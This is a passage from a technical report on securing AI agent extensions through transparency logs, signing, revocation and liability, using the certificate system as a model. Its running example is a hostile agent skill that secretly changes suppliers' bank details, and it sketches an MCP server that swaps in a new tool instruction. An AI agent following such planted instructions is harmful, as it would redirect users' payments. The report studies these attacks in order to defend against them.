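More than 18 months had passed since the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates logs and offers its customers a monitoring service. Cloudflare says it failed to notice because its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, it received too many alerts to review by hand, and it had therefore not switched on alerts for all its own domains.

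Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that the private keys never left its control. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but couldn't verify Fina's account. To misuse the certificates, an attacker would have needed the private keys and a way to redirect traffic from software that trusted Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina by default, but the Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android stores didn't. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the public logs, and most software that uses Cloudflare's lookup service doesn't require logging.

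Unmitigated Risk (2025) argues that alerts don't reliably lead to a remedy and that attackers can search the logs for the most careless CAs. It still defends the logs because many false certificates would stay hidden without them, and because nobody knows how many attackers they deter.

Google found a certificate in 2015 because it was looking for its own name, but no one was effectively checking Fina's certificates, even though they were public. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, from a site for people who build such systems, distinguishes checking that an operator runs the log correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and says developers often forget the second check. A log needs readers who have a reason to look and know what to do when they find something.

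### Who would read a log of extensions

The stranger who wrote invoice-reader knows which versions are genuine, just as the bank knows which certificates it ordered. If a public log recorded every release, a simple monitor could email the stranger whenever a new version appeared. If agents also refused unlogged versions, an attacker who took over the repository would have to log a hostile version before agents would accept it, and that would trigger the email. The alert should go to an address outside the account that publishes the skill, since the attacker may control that account.

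This depends on an honest and attentive publisher. An abandoned skill may have no one watching it, and the author of a hostile one won't report it. In these cases, security researchers, competing reviewers or platform staff would have to read the log. They can't tell from a name and a hash whether a skill is harmful, so they also need the files. Marketplaces should therefore keep copies of the skills they delete and make them available at least to researchers.

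The log would also expose a trick that checksums alone don't catch. transparency.dev describes a download service that gives some users a different program along with a matching checksum. The users' computers detect no problem because the service supplied both. If each checksum must appear in a public log, the service has to leave evidence of the different program.

### Sigstore: certificates that last for minutes

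Sigstore is an open-source signing system that already combines signatures with a public log. It removes the need for a publisher to guard a signing key for years. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies it to agent cards, the documents with which agents introduce themselves to other agents:

1. An automated build on GitHub obtains a token from GitHub that identifies the repository and the build process.
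2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for minutes.
3. The build process signs the card, along with a statement of which source code it came from.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature, the certificate and that statement.
5. The build process discards the private key.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone checks the card, but the log entry shows that the signature dates from the few minutes when the certificate was valid. Checking the signature therefore depends on the log, which also helps people find errors afterwards.

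Red Hat built the check into Rossoctl, an open-source program for managing agents on a company's servers. Rossoctl verifies the signature and the log entry, and checks that the card came from the expected repository and build process. In audit mode, it reports failures without blocking anything, so that companies can find problems before they enforce the rule. For now, even with enforcement on, it accepts cards that have no signature so that older cards keep working. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore leave the signature off.

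Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* describes a similar check for MCP servers in ToolHive, the company's own software. The servers come as container images, and ToolHive's registry lists the repository and build process that should have produced each one. ToolHive compares this listing with the signed record, then runs the server, warns the user (the default) or blocks it.

Sigstore doesn't use long-lived signing keys that a thief could steal, but somebody who takes over the repository can run the official build process and get a genuine certificate. The hostile version would then have a valid signature and a log entry, and the publisher would have to read the log to discover it. Red Hat also points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent has the skills its card lists.

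### What the log should record

In the talk *Modern Transparency Logs*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reduces the design of a log to three questions: what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. For extensions, four kinds of entry look useful.

| Entry | Contents | Who has a reason to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Name, version, hash of the files, publisher's identity | The publisher |
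| Review verdict | Hash of the files, reviewer, type of check, tools and their versions, result | Competing reviewers and researchers |
| Withdrawal | Hash or name, who withdrew it, date and reason | Platforms and organisations that installed it |
| Changed tool description | Server's address, hashes of the old and new descriptions, date | The server's customers and platforms |

The first could contain just a package, version and hash, as in Valsorda's example entry. Before installing invoice-reader, the accountant's agent would compute the hash of the downloaded files, ask for an inclusion proof and stop if there was none. This check would also have caught the substituted code in Plugin4Shell, unless the attacker had logged it first.

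Logged verdicts are most useful when a reviewer turns out to be careless or compromised. A platform could then use them to list every approval from the affected period, which nobody could do for DigiNotar. Log entries that name the scanner and its version would also show what a "Pass" meant on a given day, even after a marketplace switches scanners, as ClawHub has.

The log should also include rejections. If it held only approvals, a publisher could try one reviewer after another until one approved, and nobody would see the refusals. Publishers could fairly object that scanners flag many harmless skills and that a public rejection damages their reputation. To address this, the log could also record successful appeals and distinguish automated alarms from reviewers' final decisions.

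An extension log should limit who can add what. Certificate logs accept only certificates from listed CAs, partly to keep out spam. An extension log could accept releases from publishers who have proved control of a name, and verdicts from any reviewer who signs them. Each platform would decide which reviewers' verdicts to trust.

### Remote servers and private extensions

A log of releases works for files on the accountant's computer, but outsiders cannot compute the hash of code on the publisher's own server. The publisher could log a hash, but nobody could check that the server was running the matching code. Outsiders can see only the tools the server offers, including their names, descriptions and required inputs.

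Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues (2026), in *Cartograph*, show one way to record what was vouched for. In their system, the organisation that runs the agents uses its own language model to describe each tool, then signs each description together with a hash of the tool's technical definition. In a test with 374 tools on 22 servers, signing all the records took less than 50 milliseconds. Agyemang and colleagues say that the signature doesn't establish that a tool is harmless.

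A log of such hashes could still reveal some attacks. If the ledger's MCP server presented a new instruction, the agent could see that the description didn't match the latest entry and stop. The agent would have to check the description in every session, because a server can wait before switching it, as in the NSA's example. The check would miss a server that kept its description but changed the account numbers.

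For that, the accountant would need a record of what the agent did. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same kind of hash tree to the actions of agents on a user's own computer. Its system, PunkGo, recorded actions with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds. Such a record could show which tool had changed a supplier's details, so the accountant wouldn't have to attribute the change to a typing mistake. PunkGo doesn't protect against someone with full administrative control of the computer, who could rebuild the whole log.

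A public log entry may reveal too much about a private extension. The name alone could give away a secret, as with a skill called "merger-with-acme". Browsers face the same problem with certificates for companies' internal websites. Keeler explains that Firefox doesn't require logging for certificates from a company's own private CA, and that companies can set policies to exempt internal names from the requirement. Agent platforms could similarly let a firm approve its own extensions without logging them publicly.

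A firm that wants the protection of a log could publish only signed hashes of its skills. Sigsum, a design for such a log, aims to help a key's owner notice when somebody else signs with it. The firm would see a signature it hadn't made, while outsiders would learn nothing about the skill. The hash should cover the skill's whole folder, because anyone could guess a short name and check the guess against its hash. This protects the firm from impostors but not from its own bad code, since outsiders can't review it.

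### Logs that show people different records

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees and show the accountant's agent one that contains a hostile version of invoice-reader, and the publisher one that doesn't. Every proof would be correct within its own tree. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

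The usual defence is to add witnesses, which are independent services that sign a log's root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen from that log. Valsorda, quoted in the forum thread *building a transparent keyserver*, explains that users who check these signatures can be sure they see the same log as others, unless enough witnesses collude with the operator.

The number of dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get two different trees signed depends on how many signatures agents require. Suppose agents require three signatures from five witnesses. The operator could show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more, so it needs only one dishonest witness to sign both. If agents require four signatures, it needs three dishonest witnesses. In general, with *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, where *q* is more than half of *n*, the operator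 needs 2*q* − *n* dishonest witnesses. But requiring more signatures also makes the system easier to interrupt. If agents require four signatures out of five, two witnesses going offline would block every new root.

Witnesses also need to be independent of the platforms. In 2019, Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that Chrome and Apple relied on logs from only five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Several of these operators were also CAs, so they ran logs meant to expose their own certificates. A log of extensions run only by Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same weakness.

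### More entries than anyone can read

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If 500,000 extensions each released a new version every week, and each release led to four further entries for verdicts and changes, the log would gain 130 million entries a year. An inclusion proof would take 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. Certificate logs are much larger. The ones Google tracked grew from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion during 2019, counting certificates that appeared in several logs more than once. Shorter certificate lifetimes will add to this, which is one reason for Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed format that builds logging into the issuing process.

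Daily scans could make the extension log grow faster. Three scanners that checked every extension each day would add nearly 550 million verdicts a year, most of them the same as the previous day's. The log should record a verdict only when the verdict or the scanner changes.

The main constraint is people's attention, rather than storage. The stranger would get about one alert a week and easily spot a false release. A company with hundreds of extensions would soon be in Cloudflare's position, with too many alerts to review, so its monitor should compare each entry with the company's own build records and report only those that don't match.

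Platforms can also test whether anyone reads the logs. Google already submits test certificates to logs to check that their operators publish entries on time, as Korzhitskii and Carlsson describe. A platform could similarly log an occasional fake release under the name of a consenting publisher, without making any files available to users, and measure how long it takes someone to complain.

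## Withdrawing trust from an extension, an attestor or an algorithm

A complaint about a hostile release protects users only if their software then stops accepting that release. Suppose a researcher shows that the version of invoice-reader on the accountant's computer changes suppliers' account numbers. The marketplace can remove the skill from its catalogue within minutes, but the accountant's copy keeps working. CAs have long had the same problem with certificates already in use.

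### How browsers learn about cancelled certificates

A CA can announce a revocation in two ways. It can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file listing the serial numbers of certificates it has cancelled, which a browser can download and search. It can also run a server that reports the status of individual certificates on request, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

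With OCSP, a browser asks about a single certificate instead of downloading a long list of revoked ones, but Ferry, Valadon and colleagues describe several drawbacks in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*. The browser sends its question unencrypted, so others on the network can see which site the visitor is opening. Waiting for the answer adds 100 to 300 milliseconds. An answer can also stay valid for up to seven days, so an attacker can keep presenting an answer issued before the certificate was revoked.

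When the CA did not answer, browsers usually loaded the page anyway. If they had blocked it, an outage at one CA would have taken all its customers' websites offline, and attackers could have caused such outages on purpose. But an attacker normally has to control the victim's connection to misuse a stolen website certificate, and can then also block the browser's request to the CA. The check therefore gave little protection against the attackers it was meant to stop.

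*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that about 8% of the certificates websites served had been revoked, largely because of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read private keys from servers' memory. In tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, many desktop browsers skipped some or all revocation checks, and no mobile browser made any.

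Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to browsers in advance. Chrome receives CRLSets, short lists of the most dangerous revoked certificates, which Google can update several times a day. In 2015, CRLSets covered only 0.35% of all revocations. They suit emergencies, such as the same-day block of eMudhra's weak intermediates, better than routine revocations.

Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses the revocations from nearly all CAs into a small database. Ferry and colleagues report that it updates every 12 hours and that users download about 300 kilobytes a day. Because the database is already on the computer, the browser doesn't have to look up revocations online when a page opens. OCSP is being phased out. Industry rules made it optional in March 2024, and Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP servers in August 2025.

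### The 24-hour and five-day deadlines

A CA has either 24 hours or five days to revoke a faulty certificate, as InfoGuard's *Certificate Revocation* explains. The shorter deadline applies if, for example, the private key has leaked or the CA can no longer rely on its check of the domain. The longer one covers less urgent faults, such as inaccurate information in the certificate or a breach of the CA's own written policy. Ponds-White's *CP/CPS Content Consistency Proposal* (2026) points out that the 24-hour deadline is mandatory, while CAs have some choice of timing for the less urgent faults.

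Both deadlines are unpopular with those who must meet them. The website's owner often did nothing wrong but faces an outage, and the CA may lose a customer. The visitors the deadlines protect usually don't know anything is happening. Late revocations are therefore common, and they were among the reasons Entrust lost its place in Chrome, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes. *Voting Period Begins*, a proposal that CAs and browser makers later adopted, argues that the 24-hour rule has always implied that owners can replace any certificate within a day, but concedes that practice has not kept up.

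Some revocations also seem out of proportion to the fault. In April 2026, the CA SSL.com revoked certificates en masse because a supplier's software had not performed domain checks exactly as required. Its *Compliance Update* (2026) reports that the checks had still given matching results and that nobody had found an incorrect validation. Critics of the deadlines can cite cases like this, but a CA that could decide for itself which of its mistakes were harmless would have a strong incentive to excuse most of them.

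Minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2026) record a proposal for a narrower exception, which would allow slower revocation, or none, when a CA breaks a promise in its own policy that was stricter than the common rules. This seems sensible, because the present rule punishes CAs for making specific promises.

### DigiCert's mass revocation in 2024

In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had been skipping a small step in one of its domain checks since about 2019. Customers pass this check by adding a record containing a random value to the domain's settings. In some variants, the value must begin with an underscore, which ordinary website names can't contain. Without it, somebody who controls only a subdomain might be able to create the record and pass the check for the whole domain. According to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, the error affected about 0.4% of DigiCert's domain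 validations, or 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

The flaw concerned proof of control, so DigiCert had 24 hours. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the delay, gives this timeline in universal time:

- **29 July, 22:36:** DigiCert identified the affected certificates and told customers that it would revoke them within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 11:33:** It learned that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, had asked a court to stop the revocation.
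- **30 July, 19:01:** The court granted a temporary restraining order.
- **30 July, 19:52:** DigiCert postponed the deadline for all affected certificates.
- **3 August, 19:30:** It finished revoking them.

#### The customer's court order

A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until a court can consider a dispute properly. The applicant must show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win, that its harm outweighs the other side's and that the order serves the public. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides for CAs and browser makers, summarises the arguments.

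Alegeus, which handles healthcare accounts, argued that revocation would cut people off from those accounts and expose the company to penalties and lawsuits. It said millions of consumers would suffer, while a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert. It also argued that DigiCert had broken its contract by supplying faulty certificates, and called the deadline "self-imposed".

The deadline came from the common rules, not from DigiCert itself. The objections in the slides are that the court did not see all the contract documents and that customers must accept immediate revocation when the rules require it. DigiCert later cited a clause in its terms of use that allowed immediate revocation without notice. According to the slides, CAs also need to explain to courts how the public benefits from the rules. Nobody in the case represented visitors to the affected websites, who had an interest in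 prompt revocation.

#### Why 72 certificates delayed all the others

The court order covered only 72 certificates. DigiCert itself chose to delay revoking the other 83,195 after talking to browser makers and customers about critical infrastructure. At first it had refused every request for more time. Once it accepted that some customers had exceptional circumstances, so many others claimed the same that its staff could not sort the requests in time. DigiCert therefore gave everyone until 3 August.

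Google left the decision to DigiCert, which it considered best placed to weigh the risks. Google agreed that some customers faced real difficulties and said it would not punish DigiCert for this delay alone.

Most affected customers had no software to replace certificates automatically. Many missed the notice, and some mistook DigiCert's email for phishing. A commenter on Rowley's report argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and notified customers afterwards, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would have met the deadline but taken thousands of websites offline without warning because of a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited.

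A representative of Sectigo suggested banning customers who use the courts to block revocations. DigiCert refused because this would punish customers for exercising their legal rights. Instead, it trained more staff to find affected certificates, set them a target of six hours and began monthly unannounced drills. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted on a similar duty for all CAs. Wilson (2025) explains in *Discussion Period* that each CA must keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year, which Mozilla already required.

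Ryan Dickson of Google proposed a way to avoid some mass revocations. If a CA checked each domain by three methods and one later proved faulty, the other two could keep the certificate valid. Extension platforms could use the same idea. If two independent reviewers had approved invoice-reader, a flaw in one reviewer's scanner wouldn't necessarily force a recall.

### Leaked keys that nobody revoked

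DigiCert knew which certificates were faulty, but a CA may never hear that a private key has leaked. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, had collected 945,560 private keys from public code on GitHub and public software packages on Docker Hub. Ferry and colleagues, who work at GitGuardian and Google, compared these keys with the certificates in public logs and matched 42,690 keys to 139,767 certificates. Most of the other keys probably had nothing to do with websites.

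On 12 September 2025, 2,622 of the matched keys still had a valid certificate. Anyone who found one of these keys could impersonate the website to visitors whose traffic they could redirect. The researchers found only 80 revoked certificates, and CAs had marked just three of these as having a compromised key. About a fifth of the 1,888 keys from GitHub had been public for at least two years.

The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 organisations and other contacts, and received 54 answers. Even companies they had almost certainly identified correctly replied only 36% of the time. They then turned to the CAs, which wouldn't share customers' contact details but would revoke a certificate if shown proof that its key had leaked. They submitted 2,193 certificates to nine CAs.

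| Status in January 2026 | Keys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate expired | 1,534 | 58% |
| Revoked | 484 | 18.5% |
| Outside CRLite's coverage | 520 | 19.8% |
| Still valid | 84 | 3% |

Expiry removed about three times as many of these certificates as revocation did, even after a campaign to have them revoked. At least 78 of those that CRLite did not cover were still in use.

Expiry doesn't protect against a leaked key if the owner renews the certificate with the same key. One leaked key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years. The CAs said they had blocked the reported keys from future certificates, but each CA keeps its own list. Ferry and colleagues propose a public log of compromised keys that every CA could check before it signs. A similar log would help extension platforms, because a publisher's stolen key is equally dangerous on any marketplace.

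### Which old signatures remain valid

A browser checks a website's certificate at each visit, so a revocation only has to apply to future visits. A signed program or skill may have been on the user's computer for months, so the revocation date determines which old files remain trusted, as it did after the theft of DigiCert's signing certificates.

Suppose a thief steals the signing key for invoice-reader on 1 March, and the publisher finds out on 1 June.

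| Version and signing date | Revoked from 1 June | Revoked from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's version, 1 February | Trusted | Trusted |
| Publisher's version, 1 April | Trusted | Rejected |
| Thief's version, 1 May | Trusted | Rejected |

The earlier date blocks the hostile version, but it also blocks the genuine April version until the publisher signs it again. A CA that wants to spare its customer this trouble may choose a date that is too late. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found that CAs had set wrong revocation dates for Windows signing certificates, and that signed malware stayed valid as a result.

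The same choice arises when a platform withdraws trust from an attestor. If an intruder had access to the testing company's signing key from 1 March, every approval since then is suspect. If nobody can establish when the intrusion began, the platform has to reject every approval the company has signed, as browser makers did with DigiNotar. With a public log of approvals, the testing company could confirm which ones were genuine, and the platform could keep those.

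### Expiry as a substitute for revocation

Because revocation is so unreliable, CAs and browser makers have agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) adopted a schedule for this in April 2025, and the table below lists the dates from its *Latest Baseline Requirements*.

If nobody revokes a stolen certificate, the thief can use it until it expires. For a certificate with a lifetime of *L* days and a theft that is equally likely on any of them, the average exposure is

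(1/*L*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*L*</sup> (*L* − *t*) d*t* = *L*/2.

| Issued | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Optional short-lived certificates | 7 days | 3.5 days |

The average can understate the exposure. A thief who can choose the moment will steal the key just after a renewal and get nearly the whole lifetime. Many websites also renew early. If a site replaces its certificate after two thirds of its life, and the theft happens while the certificate is in use, the stolen certificate has on average two thirds of its lifetime left, or about 31 days for a 47-day certificate. The shorter limit would still reduce the exposure by the same proportion.

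DigiCert explains that certificates lasting no more than seven days don't need CRLs or OCSP. By 2029, a CA will be able to reuse a domain check for only ten days, so a certificate is less likely to name somebody who has since lost the domain. Website owners will need software to renew certificates this often, and that software would also have helped most of the customers who couldn't meet DigiCert's deadline.

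#### Expiring approvals for extensions

An approval of invoice-reader could expire too, but repeating a review costs much more than repeating a domain check. At the earlier illustrative price of $50 per careful review, reviewing 10,000 skills once would cost $500,000, and reviewing them every 47 days would cost about $3.9 million a year.

The reviewer could instead examine each version once and have software sign a short statement every few days confirming that the approval still stands. To withdraw an approval, the reviewer would stop the signing. An agent that received no new statement would stop using the skill within days, even if an attacker had blocked every warning. However, if the reviewer went out of business or its server failed, legitimate skills would also stop working.

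### Withdrawing an algorithm

A signature algorithm can also become unacceptable, along with every certificate or approval that depends on it. The CA keys that Google intends to reject in Chrome from 15 March 2027 are all ECDSA P-256 keys. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on one of these keys will see a full-page warning.

The rule covers CA keys, including those of intermediate certificates, but not a website's own key. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) gives two examples. The website of the messaging service Signal used an intermediate from Google Trust Services with a P-256 key, so it would need a new certificate. The discussion site Hacker News had its own P-256 key but would be unaffected, because the CA keys above it were of another type, P-384. Google's rule therefore affects Google's own CA, which now advises customers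 against the affected certificates.

Google presents the plan as part of its move to post-quantum cryptography, methods that should withstand quantum computers. It cites "increased urgency" but names no attack on P-256. Chrome will continue to accept P-384 and RSA keys, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could also break, so meeting the March deadline won't complete the move.

#### Smaller proofs for larger signatures

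Google is relying on Merkle Tree Certificates for the rest of the move because post-quantum signatures are large. The Chrome Root Program says that one can be more than 20 times as large as the signatures in common use, and that a secure connection often relies on more than five signatures. Five P-256 signatures take 320 bytes, so replacements 20 times as large would take 6,400 bytes.

With the new format, a CA puts many certificates into a hash tree and signs the root instead of each certificate. A browser that already has the signed root needs only an inclusion proof from the website. The proof takes 960 bytes even for a tree with a billion entries. Google announced the programme in February 2026 in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* and expects CAs to offer the certificates very early in 2027.

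#### Old signatures on extensions

Chrome's rule doesn't apply to signatures on extensions, but some signing schemes use the same type of key. Sigstore's standard signing tool has created P-256 keys for publishers by default. The MCP Registry's domain check uses Ed25519 or P-384 keys instead. For schemes with their own root certificate, such as NVIDIA's, users can read the key type from the certificate.

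Extensions may be harder to move to a new algorithm than websites, because a website gets a new certificate every few months anyway, while the stranger who signed invoice-reader may never sign that version again. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, notes that a capable quantum computer could forge the signatures that authenticate software. A forger could give a malicious file an old date, so a platform couldn't safely accept every signature dated before the change.

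If a public log had recorded the hash of invoice-reader before anyone could forge the signature, the agent could still accept that exact version, provided the log's own proofs remained secure. Platforms could also ask publishers to sign with both an old and a new algorithm for a while, so that withdrawing the old one wouldn't disable every extension at once.

### Recalling an installed extension

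Today's directories mainly stop new installations. The MCP Registry removes a server by changing its status to "deleted", and normally keeps the entry's details available. Marketplaces that copy the registry may then remove the server too, but the policy doesn't require them to. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it judges malicious, but OpenClaw's announcement of ClawHub's scans mentions no way to disable copies that users already have.

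To disable those copies, the agent's maker could send every agent a signed list of blocked versions, as browser makers do with revoked certificates. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of 10,000 blocked versions would take 320 kilobytes, about as much as Firefox users download for CRLite in a day. The agent would check the list before loading a skill and at regular intervals during a session.

A blocklist of hashes misses any altered copy, including most of the cloned skills that attackers publish. The list should therefore also include entries for publishers' keys, repositories and attestors. These broader entries block more copies but also disable more harmless skills.

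The platform also has to decide what the agent does when it can't get a fresh list. If the agent carried on as before, an attacker who blocked the updates could keep a hostile skill running, as with OCSP. If the agent stopped entirely, a platform outage would stop the accountant's work. As a compromise, the platform could let the agent keep reading invoices for a day or two without a fresh list, but not change bank details or send files.

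#### Daily scans

Daily scans can leave users exposed for hours even when the scanner recognises the attack. A hostile change made at a random time goes unscanned for 12 hours on average. If agents fetch the list of blocked versions every 12 hours, users remain exposed for another six hours on average. The total is 18 hours on average and 36 at worst, which is long enough for an agent to pay several invoices into the wrong account. Updating agents more often would shorten this time without requiring more scans.

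#### Sessions and calls in progress

After a skill's folder is deleted, its instructions may remain in the model's working context if the model has already read them, and a bundled program may still be running. A recall should therefore stop any such programs and end the session, or at least remove the skill's text from the context.

An abrupt stop can also do damage. If the agent has entered a bill but not yet recorded the payment, the accountant may later pay the bill twice. The agent should cancel an unfinished action where the ledger allows it, and otherwise list the action for the accountant to check. The notice should list what the skill could access, so that the accountant knows which records to check and which passwords to change.

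### When a recall has taken effect

A platform may consider a recall finished when it has sent the list, but some agents may not have applied it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this problem for permissions that let agents use tools. Programs called gateways stand between the agents and the tools and decide which calls to allow. The paper divides the withdrawal of a permission into six stages:

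| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The message is waiting to be sent |
| C2 | A receiving server has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving server has stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied the block and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

Under the proposal, a withdrawal counts as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. Records up to C3 can't establish this, because two systems could have identical records to that point while one blocks every call and the other has a gateway that never received the message.

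To test this, the researchers set up two receiving servers and eight gateways, with each server passing messages to four of the gateways. They then cut the link between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and stored the withdrawal, but 112 of 225 test calls went through and created files or database records. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. After the researchers restored the link, no calls got through.

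The experiment shows that a delivery receipt is poor evidence that a block works. It can't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the 112 calls were those assigned to the four disconnected gateways.

The researchers also tested an agent that chose its own next step in ten file and database tasks. They withdrew its permission after its first call. When all gateways received the withdrawal message, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. When the message stopped at the receiving server, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases.

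For a recall of invoice-reader, the equivalent of C4 would be a confirmation from each agent that it had disabled the skill. The platform could then report, for example, that 96% of known installations had confirmed and 4% had not answered. These figures would exclude copies the platform didn't know about, and an agent on a switched-off laptop couldn't confirm. Some firms may refuse to tell a platform which skills they use, but they could collect the confirmations themselves.

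### Publishers blocked by mistake

A platform that can disable installed skills can also do great harm by mistake. If it disabled every skill flagged by the example scanner described earlier, it would disable 4,950 harmless ones in a marketplace of 100,000. A scanner's alarm could justify pausing new downloads, but a person should normally confirm the danger before the platform disables copies in use.

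Existing appeals processes are informal. OpenClaw asks publishers to email its security team if ClawHub has wrongly flagged a skill. The MCP Registry asks them to open a public issue on GitHub and explain why the grounds for removal don't apply. Neither sets a deadline for an answer, and a small publisher could lose most of its users while it waits.

Two deadlines like those for certificates would suit extensions. If a skill is stealing data or redirecting payments, the platform should disable it at once and hear any appeal afterwards. If a skill has only broken a listing rule, the platform could stop new installations and give the publisher five days to correct it. The platform should define these cases in advance, since DigiCert couldn't sort its exceptions after the deadline had started. The platform's terms should also reserve the right to recall a skill without notice, because a publisher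 might seek a court order, as Alegeus did.

The accountant may need invoice-reader at the end of the month, while its publisher is still appealing. A firm that has examined the skill itself could be allowed to override the block on its own computers, just as companies can keep using a CA on their internal networks after Chrome removes it. The override should cover only the version the firm examined, and the agent should show who approved it.

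## Who is liable when an attestation is wrong

Disabling invoice-reader doesn't bring back money already sent to the wrong account. Suppose the skill changed a supplier's bank details, and the accountant's firm paid a thief $40,000 before anyone noticed. Nobody can find the thief or the stranger who wrote the skill. The testing company that approved it is still in business, so the firm would like to claim the money from that company. The firm's chances depend on what the testing company promised, whether the promise extended to the firm, and how much money the company has.

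### What a certificate authority promises, and to whom

A CA has a contract with the website owner who requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt's *Subscriber Agreement* (2026) provides certificates "as-is" and excludes all liability for losses because the certificates are free. The owner must compensate Let's Encrypt if, for example, someone's misuse of the certificate leads to a claim. The agreement gives no rights to anyone else, so visitors to more than half of the web get no promise of compensation from the CA.

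Commercial CAs publish a separate contract for website visitors. DigiCert's *Relying Party Agreement* takes effect when a visitor's device receives a certificate, and requires the visitor to read the agreement before relying on the certificate. Few visitors do, and a court might refuse to enforce terms that a visitor never saw. But the agreement also contains the warranty, so a visitor has to accept its terms to make a warranty claim.

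CAs have used these warranties to sell certificates. Comodo's *General Frequently Asked Questions* told buyers that the company had taken out insurance to pay users who lost money to a fraudster with a wrongly issued certificate. The current contract from Comodo's successor, Sectigo's *Relying Party Agreement*, is much narrower:

- The visitor must be a person, not a company, and must have read and accepted the agreement and Sectigo's statement of its practices before using the certificate.
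- The loss must come from an online transaction with a licensed bank or similar institution.
- The visitor must claim within 30 days of when they knew, or should have known, about the fraud, and before the certificate expires or Sectigo revokes it.
- The warranty excludes losses caused by illegal acts of the certificate's holder.

The last two conditions remove most of the protection. A fraudster who obtains a false certificate is its holder, and the fraud is an illegal act. Sectigo must also revoke a false certificate within days of learning about it, and revocation ends the period for claims.

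To claim under DigiCert's warranty, a visitor must have checked every certificate in the chain for revocation and been refused a refund by the card company or bank. If DigiCert doesn't answer a claim within 60 days, the claim counts as denied. SSL.com's *Relying Party Warranty* covers only card fraud that resulted from SSL.com's negligence, and deducts whatever the card company refunds.

| CA | Limit per visitor, domain-validated | Limit per visitor, extended validation | Deadline for a claim |
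|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Nothing | Not offered | None |
| DigiCert | $100 | $10,000 | 60 days after the transaction |
| Sectigo | $5,000 or $10,000 for most paid certificates | $10,000 | 30 days after discovery, while the certificate is valid |

Helme looked for a documented SSL warranty payout in 2018 and found none, as Asghari and colleagues had before (*Do SSL warranties protect you as much as rocks keep tigers away*). Helme also points out that the warranty that matters is the one on the attacker's certificate. If a thief gets a false certificate from another CA, a bank's customers gain nothing from the generous warranty the bank paid extra for on its own certificate.

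The lack of payouts doesn't prove that CAs rejected good claims. In *Limitation of Liability and Indemnification*, Markham (2017) wrote on behalf of Mozilla that there was no confirmed case of an attacker defeating the extended validation checks to get a certificate for somebody else's site. Victims of other false certificates may never have learned what caused their loss. Either way, a warranty that a CA has never had to pay out on gives it little reason to take more care.

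### The $2,000 minimum for extended validation

The industry tried to make CAs financially responsible for their most expensive certificates. *Financial Responsibility Issues Discussion* (Hall, 2006), a memo from the CA GeoTrust, recommended that CAs offering extended validation carry insurance. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* still requires CAs to carry $2 million of general liability cover and $5 million of professional liability cover, unless they have at least $500 million in liquid assets and can insure themselves.

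The guidelines also do not let a CA limit its liability to less than $2,000 per website owner or visitor for each extended validation (EV) certificate. This minimum applies only to "legally recognized and provable claims", so a visitor must first have a claim that a court would accept. For certificates with lower levels of validation, the CA can set the limit at zero.

In January 2015, Hall, by then at Trend Micro, proposed replacing the insurance requirement with higher liability minimums, arguing that the required policies were a poor way to compensate people for false certificates. The minimums would have been $10,000 for extended validation certificates, $5,000 for organisation-validated ones and $2,000 for domain-validated ones. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 141* (2015) records 11 votes in favour and 12 against. The plan needed the support of two thirds of the CAs that voted, but only eight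 of the 18 backed it. Mozilla and Microsoft voted for it, and Google voted against.

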